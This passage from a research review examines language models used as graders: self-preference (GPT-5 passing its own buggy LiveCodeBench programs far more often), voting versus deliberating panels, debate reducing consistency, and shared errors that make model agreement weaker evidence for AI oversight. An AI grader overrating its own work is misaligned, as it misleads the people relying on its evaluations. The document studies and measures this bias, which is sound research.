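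The researchers also calculated how much each grader shifted each answerer's total score, after subtracting the grader's general leniency or strictness. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points out of 100, the basis for the paper's warning that scores can move by up to 10 points. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points. No other model gave itself more than 2.6, and five of the 12 marked themselves down, so the tendency to favour one's own answers is weaker than the paper's phrase "clear diagonal pattern" suggests.

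GPT-5 led by 8 points when graded by the five-model majority, so a shift of 4.6 points would not have wrongly put it first. The same shift could easily change the order further down, where Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 30B were within 1.5 points of one another.

Self-preference seemed stronger on some topics than on others. When graders judged their own answers, the odds of overrating rose about twice as much on criteria about emergency referrals as on criteria with no theme. For criteria about communication, the estimate was 6.5 times as much, but the margin of error was so wide that the true figure could be close to 1. Criteria with negative points had a much smaller effect, about 8%.

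All the HealthBench results depend on the five-model majority being right. When GPT-5 passes one of its own answers and the majority fails it, GPT-5 may be correct. The majority could also hide some self-preference, because every grader was either in it or from the same model family as one of its members. Leaving each grader's family out of the majority raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

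### What a mixed panel removed

If self-preference is specific to each grader, a vote among graders from different model families should dilute it. Pombal and colleagues tested this with a panel of five graders, one from each family. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.2 when GPT-5 graded alone to 4.2 with the panel. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs, it fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

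GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so the panel could pass one of GPT-5's failures only if at least two graders from other families also passed it. GPT-5's favouritism alone can't explain the remaining ratio of 4.2. The other graders must have missed the same bugs, probably because the bugs were subtle.

### Two medical studies

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used newer models and a different measure. They had eight models answer 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians. Each model then ranked all the answers to each question from best to worst, without seeing which model had written each one. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote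 it ranked it third, the self-preference is one position.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions. The effect ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same 200 questions, the average fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, when the graders could see the models' names, so hiding names does little to prevent this bias.

The researchers also removed the rubric for 100 questions and asked only for an overall ranking. Self-preference was 1.26 positions, almost the same as with the rubric. They conclude that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference, but their evidence covers only the kind of rubric they used. It asked for marks from 0 to 5 on broad qualities such as accuracy and clinical utility, and the graders were free to ignore those marks when they ranked the answers. A rubric of specific yes-or-no criteria that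 determined the final score would leave less room for a grader's general liking for an answer to affect the result.

Other evidence suggests that structured comparisons can reduce self-preference. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. Comparing the answers on one quality at a time, instead of overall, reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. More capable models were not reliably less biased, which fits GPT-5's results on LiveCodeBench.

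The choice of measure can reverse the result for a model. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other graders did, but scored them 0.75 points lower out of 5. It may be a strict marker, which would lower its scores but not affect its rankings.

Ranks also limit how much self-preference a model can show when other models already rank its answers highly. The other models placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so Opus 5 could move them up by only about one position. Its measured self-preference of 0.97 is almost the maximum possible, so its place in the middle of the table doesn't show that it is less biased than the GPT models.

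Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study compares models only with one another. A model that ranks its own answer higher than the other models do may occasionally be right. It is much less likely that all eight are right, since their answers can't all belong higher in the same ranking.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) does include physicians' marks. Five models answered 3,800 questions from a collection of medical flashcards, and ten physicians and nine model graders marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as closely as an individual physician did (kappa 0.69 against 0.71).

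Five of the graders had also supplied answers. Four of them marked their own answers correct 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points more often than graders from other families did for the same answers. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct 4.4 points less often. In five of six comparisons, graders also favoured answers from another model in their own family, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

These differences may exaggerate self-preference because the researchers did not subtract each grader's general leniency. A grader whose pass rate is 10 points higher for everyone's answers would appear to favour its own by 10 points. To correct for this, the researchers could calculate how often each grader passes answers that the physicians failed, separately for its own answers and for unrelated models' answers. That would give the same ratio that Pombal and colleagues used, with the physicians supplying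 the correct verdicts.

### Why ANY-TO-BENCH found no self-preference

Lin's study of ANY-TO-BENCH, a tool that grades exam answers against official ones, found that neither of its two models favoured its own answers. That could be luck, since half of the 12 graders on HealthBench had no ratio clearly above 1. Two graders picked at random from those 12 would both look unbiased nearly a quarter of the time.

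But the Stanford study by Ansari and colleagues also included one of Lin's models, Claude Sonnet 5, which ranked its own answers 0.65 positions too high. Lin's other model, GPT-5.6 Luna, belongs to the same series as the two models with the largest self-preference in that study. The choice of models is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The official answers probably made a difference. A grader that has misunderstood a question can see from the official answer that its own answer is wrong.

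This works best when grading only requires a comparison. The LiveCodeBench graders also had a sound standard, since a test specifies what a program should do, but they still had to work out what the program would do. When grading its own code, GPT-5 could repeat the mistake it had made when writing it.

The kind of question seems to matter more in this way than because of how objective it is. IFEval and LiveCodeBench both have objective criteria, but the highest ratio was 1.5 on one and 20 on the other. Lin's essay questions were the least objective in that study, but their marks were too similar to show much either way.

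Part of the disagreement may also arise because one study used marks and the other used ranks. A model that slightly prefers its own answer may give it the same mark as another good answer, but a ranking without ties forces the model to put one of them first. In the Stanford study, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its own answers 0.09 points less out of 5 than the other graders did, so by marks alone it showed no self-preference there either. Researchers could separate these explanations by having the same eight models mark and rank one set of exam answers, first with the official answers and then without them.

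## Panels of models that vote or deliberate

A vote, like the one that reduced GPT-5's self-preference, is one way to combine graders' marks. Graders can also deliberate, reading one another's marks or reasons and then revising their own. Anyone setting up a panel has to decide how to combine the marks and whether the graders should deliberate first.

### Combining independent marks

In the simplest panels, each grader works alone and a program combines the results, by majority vote for yes-or-no verdicts or by averaging for numerical marks. Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, give a general formula for a weighted average over graders and criteria:

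final score = Σᵢ vᵢ × (Σⱼ wⱼ × Sᵢⱼ)

Here Sᵢⱼ is the mark grader *i* gives on criterion *j*, wⱼ is the weight of that criterion, and vᵢ is the weight of that grader. Each set of weights adds to 1. The inner sum gives one grader's overall mark, and the outer sum averages those marks across the panel. Graders have equal weight by default, but one that has done better on similar work can have more.

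Suppose three graders mark an answer about ibuprofen from 1 to 5, with a weight of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for clarity:

| Grader | Accuracy | Clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4.7 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1.9 |

Only C noticed that the answer leaves out the kidneys. The average with equal weights is 3.9, but the median (the middle mark) is 4.7. Li and colleagues' voting rule gives 5 if more than half of the graders' overall marks exceed a threshold of 4.5, and 1 otherwise, so this answer gets 5. Of the three results, only the average reflects C's objection, and only partly.

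The median is meant for the opposite case, where only C is wrong. *ProofPaths* (2026), a system for assessing students' solutions, uses the median of three marks because a single stray mark can't pull it outside the range of the other two. The marks alone can't show whether the outlier is wrong or the only correct one.

Some panels weight votes by each model's stated confidence. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison in which weighting worked slightly better than a plain vote once the researchers calibrated the confidence figures.

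### The Language Model Council

Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Council*, had 20 models write a test, take it and mark one another:

1. Each model expanded five short scenarios from a human-written collection into detailed personal dilemmas, making 100 in total. In one scenario, a woman learns that her younger brother is being bullied, but he begs her not to tell their parents.
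2. Every model answered every dilemma.
3. Every model compared each answer with one from a fixed opponent, Qwen1.5-32B, in both orders.

A typical grader's ranking could statistically separate 53.3% of the pairs of models. The council's ranking separated 73.7% by majority vote, 74.7% by averaging, and 90.5% when every grader's verdict counted as a separate result. The last figure is probably too high, because treating 20 verdicts on the same answer as separate evidence narrows the margins of error even if the graders all make the same mistake.

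In this study, 102 people also compared answers from nine of the models, and the council's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with theirs. Nearly all the individual graders had lower correlations, although one, DBRX, did about as well (0.917). Two smaller councils, one made up of the smallest models, each reached 0.88. With only nine models to rank, these differences don't mean much.

Simulations with smaller councils suggested that the benefit of adding graders diminished after about nine. Graders that answered at random also had less effect on larger councils.

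Panels are less able to correct a bias built into the test itself. The council ranked Qwen1.5-110B first, ahead of GPT-4o, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that Qwen had an advantage because it was compared with a smaller model from its own family. Every grader made the same comparison, so adding graders would not have removed any such advantage.

### Ways for graders to confer

In a debate, one grader gives a mark, a critic objects, and the grader revises or defends the mark, sometimes over several rounds. Some systems assign sides. *MADRAG* (2026), for example, scores essays using an "Advocate" that describes only the essay's strengths, a "Skeptic" that responds, and a third model that sets the mark.

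Each member of a panel discussion gives its own marks. Li and colleagues had graders respond in turn, so the second saw the first's marks and the third saw both sets. In *LLM Agents at the Roundtable* (2025), each grader writes a rubric and marks the essay against it before the discussion starts, so the graders can disagree about the criteria as well as the essay.

Another model can also review the graders' judgments, then pick the best one or write a new one based on all of them.

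Li and colleagues compared several of these designs on a task with known answers. GPT-4o mini first chose which answer was better in each of 350 pairs from JudgeBench, and was right 61.7% of the time. A panel of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored those verdicts and kept the ones it scored highly. The kept verdicts were right 77.3% of the time when the panel used a vote, 75.6% with a weighted average and 72.6% with a discussion, but only 65.4% when a further model summarised the discussion and set the score.

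The panel had two members, so "more than half" meant both. This rule keeps fewer verdicts, which may explain why voting beat averaging, and the measure does not count correct verdicts that the panel threw away. The comparison between voting and discussion is fairer because the discussion also ended in a vote. Still, graders that have just conferred are likely to agree more often and so keep more verdicts. Discussion also cost twice as much.

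### Three models mark an oral exam

Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, used deliberation to grade real students. Two cohorts at New York University, 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026, took an oral exam on managing AI products. A voice system questioned each student about their own project and a case from the course. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model then marked the transcripts:

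1. Each model gave a mark from 0 to 4 for each of five qualities, such as problem framing and experimentation, and quoted the transcript in support.
2. Each model read the other two's marks, reasons and quotations, labelled only "Peer 1" and "Peer 2". It then revised its marks or defended them.
3. Claude, acting as chair, read both rounds and set the final grade out of 20.

Agreement rose sharply between the first two steps:

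| | Autumn, before | Autumn, after | Spring, before | Spring, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three marks identical | 29% | 74% | 49% | 86% |
| Marks 2 or more points apart | 11% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

The spring panel agreed more from the start, perhaps because it used a newer version of Gemini. The researchers had also changed how the exam was run.

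Some revisions did follow from an argument. One grader lowered a student's mark for problem framing after another pointed out that the student had never worked through the project's second-order effects. Ipeirotis and Rizakos believe that most of the convergence came from reasoning of this kind, partly because the most lenient model changed its scores the most. In autumn, Gemini's average total before deliberation was 16.3, compared with 13.7 for GPT-5.4 and 13.0 for Claude. After deliberation, Gemini's average fell by 1.3 points, while Claude's rose by 0.9 and GPT-5.4's by 0.3.

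But the model furthest from the others would also move the most if every model's marks moved towards the middle. The three first-round averages have a mean of 14.3, and each model's average moved about half to two-thirds of the way towards it. The mean was still 14.3 after deliberation, so the class average was the same as if the independent marks had been averaged, though individual students' marks may have changed.

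The researchers compared the autumn marks with human marks only informally. The instructor and a teaching assistant independently marked all 36 exams. The instructor's marks were closest to Gemini's, the ones that deliberation lowered. After reading the passages that the stricter models quoted, the instructor accepted most of their lower marks.

The instructor may have been too generous at first, which Ipeirotis and Rizakos attribute partly to knowing which topics the course had taught poorly. The models' evidence may also have been more persuasive than it should have been. People in the MT-Bench study also sometimes changed their minds after seeing GPT-4's verdict. Either way, the instructor's revised view is not an independent check.

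Without blind expert marks, the rise in agreement shows that three models can settle on a common reading of a rubric, but not that the grades became more accurate. Ipeirotis and Rizakos don't claim greater accuracy. A common reading still has some value, because a student's grade then depends less on which model does the marking. One hint that the marks reflect what students know is that the average for experimentation rose from 1.94 out of 4 in autumn to 2.70 in spring, after the instructors gave the topic more class time. However, different students took the spring exam, and the panel had changed.

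High agreement after deliberation also makes disagreement less useful as a warning. The system sends an exam to a person if Claude and GPT-5.4 still differ by more than one point out of 20, or if Gemini is more than two points from their midpoint. This rule flagged one of the 37 spring exams. Deliberation had already removed many of the differences between the models' scores, and a mistake that all three made would never trigger the rule. Since grading cost less than a dollar per exam, there should be money for people to check some unflagged exams too.

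### Bias after the first round of debate

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, measured whether debate makes graders more or less biased. A grader compared two answers and gave a verdict. A critic, which the researchers had encouraged to disagree, then responded, and the grader could change its verdict. The exchange lasted three rounds. The researchers ran each comparison again with a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the answers, padding one of them, or adding a note that most people preferred one. They counted how often the verdict stayed the same.

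The table shows results on MT-Bench questions when the order of the answers was swapped. PINE, in the last row, is a method that alters a model so that the order of the answers cannot affect its output.

| Grader | Critic | No debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
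| R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% | 61.7% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Model altered with PINE | 79.3% | 81.7% | 82.5% | 83.1% |

With ordinary critics, consistency fell in the first round for every pairing and every kind of bias, and further rounds did not restore it. Some of this drop may be instability rather than bias, because a debate gives a verdict more chances to change and the measure counts any change. The last row suggests that the critic matters more than the debate itself, since a critic without the bias made the grader more consistent and one with the same bias made it less consistent.

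The reviewing-model design did much better. Several graders judged the answers independently, and another model then either chose one of their judgments or wrote its own. Consistency was usually within 2% of a single grader's. It was lower when the reviewer had only two judgments, but having more judgments made the reviewer less sensitive to the order of the answers. When GPT-4o mini wrote its own verdict from four judgments, its consistency on a second set of questions rose from 79.3% to 85.4%. Overall, though, Ma and colleagues found no sign that the design consistently beats a single grader.

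This is compatible with the poor result that Li and colleagues got with a summarising model. Their summariser read a discussion in which the graders had already influenced one another. They also measured whether verdicts were correct, while Ma and colleagues measured whether verdicts were stable.

### Deliberation when the right answer is known

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether deliberation makes panels more accurate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about a little-known technology, one true and one false. A panel of three or seven graders read the arguments and chose between the statements. The researchers had given some graders on each panel a true background belief and others a false one, so that they would disagree.

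Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 53.8% of the time when they voted. When they discussed the question first, their members were right 50.0% of the time. Panels that had to reach a consensus were right 44.0% of the time. Most of the loss in accuracy occurred in panels where the majority had started with the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

The graders tended to conform to the majority. Without a consensus requirement, graders in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Outnumbered graders who had been given the true belief abandoned the right answer more often (25.8%) than those given the false belief adopted it (17.7%).

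Panels of seven drawn from several models did better. Among outnumbered graders, 27.8% of those with the false belief switched to the true one, while only 11.1% of those with the true belief switched to the false one. The members' average accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during deliberation. This is the best evidence here for deliberation, but it doesn't show that deliberation beats voting. If four members are right and persuade the other three, the panel's average accuracy rises from 57% to 100%, but a vote would have given the right answer anyway. The researchers did not test voting among the mixed panels.

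Discussion made no real difference for the study's human graders either. They were right 63.0% of the time after reading the arguments and 62.2% after discussing them.

### Agreement among neighbours

On a large panel, each grader may see only a few of the others. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (September 2026), Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues arranged 50 copies of a model in a ring. Each copy first estimated the time of an event, and these estimates followed the order of the hours on a clock from one copy to the next. Each copy then saw its nearest neighbours' estimates and updated its own, typically for 30 turns.

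When GPT-5 mini used more than minimal reasoning, all 20 trials ended with neighbours close together but the panel spread around the clock. A model at 3:00 had neighbours at about 2:30 and 3:30, so moving to their average would leave it at 3:00. The researchers then changed which models saw one another, keeping the number of neighbours the same, and all 25 trials ended in consensus.

This pattern needs a circular scale and can't arise in a three-member panel where all members see each other. The starting order also favoured it. The experiment still shows that a panel can go from disagreement to consensus without gaining any information about the question. In a further test, the models scored short passages from 1 to 100. Rewiring again made agreement more even across the panel, but Hirota and colleagues had no correct scores for comparison, so they make no claim about accuracy.

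### What tools add

Deliberation helps most when one grader knows something the others have missed. If grader C in the ibuprofen example can quote a reliable source on the kidneys, a discussion lets C give A and B a good reason to lower their marks, whereas in a vote they would outvote C. However, a grader without a source can be just as persuasive.

Agent-based graders try to deal with this by gathering evidence before giving a verdict. They might run a program, search for a document or inspect files that another agent has changed. For instance, a grader that ran the LiveCodeBench tests would not have had to guess the results from the code, as GPT-5 did.

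The gains so far are uneven. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares graders on three benchmarks of answer pairs. According to its January edition, deliberation "ensures collective robustness". The November edition, which includes these measurements, is more cautious. All the graders below use small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Grader | How it works | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
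|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Uses tools while reasoning | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Several graders check different aspects | 82.9% | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| VerifiAgent | Chooses a tool for each kind of reasoning | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Think-RM | Reasons without tools | 86.0% | 73.9% | 64.6% |
| RM-R1 | Reasons without tools | 80.1% | 72.4% | 67.7% |

TIR-Judge did very well, but the other two agent-based graders mostly did worse than the ordinary ones. Training may matter more than design, because TIR-Judge, Think-RM and RM-R1 were all trained for grading, whereas the other two agent-based graders ran on a general-purpose model. The benchmarks also use fixed pairs of answers, which often leave little to look up, so they probably understate the benefit of gathering evidence. You et al. warn that tools introduce their own errors, such as weak search results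 or a misread output, and that deliberation can spread them.

### When to vote

Independent voting or averaging is better than deliberation when all the graders have the same material and none of them can look anything up. Deliberation then adds no new evidence and may lead a correct minority to back down. It is especially risky when the graders are copies of one model or must reach a consensus. Independent marks are also better if a person will use disagreement among the graders to choose which answers to check.

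Results are more mixed for panels that solve problems instead of grading them. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks, but consensus did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks, perhaps because one member can supply a fact that the others lack.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), none of the three panels that took the median mark reliably beat the most accurate single grader. A panel is still a sensible hedge for a developer who doesn't know which grader is most accurate. Adding members helps less than it might seem because graders share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine was worth only about two independent votes.

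If some graders have evidence that others lack, a developer can collect independent marks first, then let the graders confer, and keep both sets of marks. For the oral exam, experts could then mark a random sample of transcripts blind. Their marks would show whether the deliberated grades were closer to the truth than a plain average of the first round.

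## What agreement between models shows about correctness

When graders share errors, a vote among them corrects fewer mistakes than it would if their errors were independent. Shared errors also make graders agree more often, so the panel looks more reliable than it is.

Suppose two graders give pass-or-fail verdicts and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They agree on 68% of items, and 94% of the verdicts they agree on are right.

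Now suppose the two graders share a blind spot covering 15% of the items, where both are always wrong. On the remaining items, each errs independently about 5.9% of the time, so each is still wrong on 20% of all items. Both are now right on about 75% of items and both are wrong on about 15%. The table extends the example to five such graders.

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
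| Each grader is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Two graders agree | 68% | 91% |
| Verdicts two graders agree on are right | 94% | 83% |
| Majority of five is wrong | 6% | 15% |
| Unanimous verdicts of five are wrong | 0.1% | 19% |

Agreement has risen even though reliability has fallen. Correcting for chance doesn't reveal the problem, because kappa, which makes that correction, also rises. It goes from 0.36 to 0.81 if half the answers deserve to pass and the graders wrongly pass and wrongly fail answers at the same rate.

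Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It works for any pair of graders that give yes-or-no verdicts:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the graders' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. In the blind-spot example, ρ is about 0.7, which is higher than most studies find. At a more typical 0.4, the two graders would agree on 81% of items, and 87% of those verdicts would be right. The effect is smaller than in the blind-spot example, but the verdicts they agree on are still less reliable when agreement is higher.

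### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, which had 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

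Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, including to people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. But a mistake that graders share because it is tempting harms a panel as much as any other shared mistake.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. This may be partly because the questions strong models still get wrong are the trickiest ones, or ones where the official answer key is wrong.

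Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This raised the scores of models less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. When an answer in the key is wrong, correct answers are marked wrong, so a grader that relies on its own answers may fail to identify a model that is more accurate than itself.

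*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of model similarity called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as kappa, but the chance rate depends on the models' accuracy, so two good models don't look similar just because both are usually right. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

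For example, suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3)/3 = 52% of them. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

Nine models then graded, without an answer key, written answers from 39 models. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for the answering models' accuracy, similarity and marks still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the grader. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

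Goel and colleagues call this an affinity bias, but as with GPT-5's marks for its own programs, the cause may be shared mistakes rather than a bias toward familiar work. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The models in both studies are now old, so evidence from newer models matters.

### Different kinds of grader with the same errors

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests whether graders that work in different ways make different mistakes. It compares two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models that explain their verdicts: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A decision model reads an answer and a criterion and returns a probability for each permitted verdict, without writing any text. All five models graded the same 5,003 items, which humans had also marked.

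The researchers took each decision model's 84 most confident wrong verdicts, all from sets with graded scales such as 1 to 5. The three language models had also judged these items, giving 252 verdicts for each decision model. They repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of cases and the Decider's in 86.5%.

Some overlap is expected, since strict graders will often give the same low mark. To allow for this, the researchers counted how often each language model gave that same wrong mark to other answers with the same criterion and human mark. By this baseline, the figures would have been 50.3% for Jev and 47.9% for the Decider. More expensive language models repeated Jev's confident errors almost as often (94.8%).

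Some of these "errors" may be defensible. 72 of Jev's 84 items had marks from several people, who disagreed with one another on 62 of those 72. The human raters also had each benchmark's own instructions, while most of the criteria given to the models were the researchers' versions. If the raters followed conventions that the criteria left out, every model could apply the criteria reasonably and still differ from the raters in the same way.

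The Decider is also less independent of language models than its design suggests. It is a retrained version of the language model Qwen3.8 27B, and its training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label some of the data. Jev's developer has not disclosed its training data. A grader with a new design may therefore still make the same errors as language models, though the experiment can't show whether shared errors come from training, wording or the human marks.

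### What a unanimous verdict is worth

Shared errors make agreement between models weaker evidence of correctness, but rarely worthless. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest.

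Unanimity was therefore informative, but much less than it would have been if the models had erred independently. In that case, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, rather than 9.1%. People disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the verdicts counted as wrong are debatable. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

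That figure is the number of effective votes, calculated with the formula for overlapping rubric criteria, with graders in place of criteria. Across all 1,000 items, the average error correlation was 0.39, so nine graders provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the effective votes to 1.9.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, estimates that 21 grader set-ups were worth 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel beat each of its members. On Colombian law, by contrast, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the votes didn't show which one.

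Choosing graders from different companies helps only somewhat, because their errors are still correlated. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. But in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the three most similar pairs were all from different families, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

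Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Their formula shows why the benefit is so small. For two graders that are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of items both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Replacing one of them with a grader that is wrong 15% of the time, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces that share to 8.1%. A somewhat more accurate grader can therefore reduce shared errors as much as one from a new family.

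### When models solve the problem separately

The best evidence that agreement indicates correctness comes from mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3 235B write 12 solutions to each problem, then tried several ways of picking one. In the "jury" method, four models from different companies each solved the problem without seeing the candidates, and the most common answer won.

On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, this method picked a correct answer 17 times. None of the 12 candidate answers to the other 13 problems was correct, so 17 was the maximum possible. Taking the most common of Qwen's own 12 answers gave a correct answer 11 times, and letting Qwen score its own solutions did so 9 times.

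Agreement was a good sign of correctness here because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two models that make different mistakes rarely reach the same number. The whole panel never agreed on a wrong answer in either the 2024 or the 2025 AIME set. It agreed on a wrong answer for 3.0% of questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 14.3% in MMLU-Pro, a broader test. Both are multiple-choice, so each question has fewer possible wrong answers.

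Agreement is the weakest evidence of correctness on a yes-or-no criterion, because there is only one wrong verdict. Any two graders that are wrong on the same item will agree, even if they misread it in different ways. Liu's results therefore don't carry over directly to rubric grading. They do suggest asking graders to name the errors they find, since two graders that independently point to the same faulty step give stronger evidence than two that merely mark the answer as failed. This can't help when graders pass a bad answer, as in the ibuprofen example, because they have found no errors to compare.

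Gorbett and colleagues describe another check that needs no answer key. They give each model a claim and its opposite separately, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both must share an error. When the models gave their verdicts as text, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted.

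The check can't expose two models that both accept a false claim and reject its negation, because their answers are consistent. For example, two graders could both wrongly answer yes to "ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril" and no to "ibuprofen is not safe with lisinopril", and they would pass the check.

### Raising agreement without getting closer to people

If graders disagree because a criterion is vague, rewriting the criterion should reduce the disagreement. *Agreement Without Alignment* reports an October 2026 test of this idea. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses, measures and rules before collecting any results, which makes it harder to pick favourable findings afterwards.

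They used three sets of work that people had already marked: news summaries from SummEval, medical replies from HealthBench and conversational replies from a collection called USR. The five graders were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure had four steps:

1. A model split each rubric into smaller criteria, except for HealthBench, which already had 34. This gave 75 in total.
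2. The five graders applied every criterion to a small development set, and the researchers ranked the criteria by how often pairs of graders disagreed.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the most contested criteria, using the disputed items and the graders' reasons. Where possible, it added examples that all five graders had passed or failed.
4. The graders marked new items with the rewritten rubric.

The researchers never used human marks to choose or rewrite a criterion. They also made a control rubric by rewriting the same number of other criteria in the same way, to check whether any gain came simply from adding words and examples.

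The nine main comparisons are below, with 95% intervals in brackets. The researchers had decided to count a gain in agreement among graders only if it was at least 0.05 on Krippendorff's alpha and its interval excluded zero. They measured agreement with people using rank correlations for SummEval and USR, and a score based on correct verdicts (macro F1) for HealthBench.

| Dataset | Graders with one another, compared with original rubric | Graders with people, compared with original rubric | Graders with one another, compared with control |
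|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |

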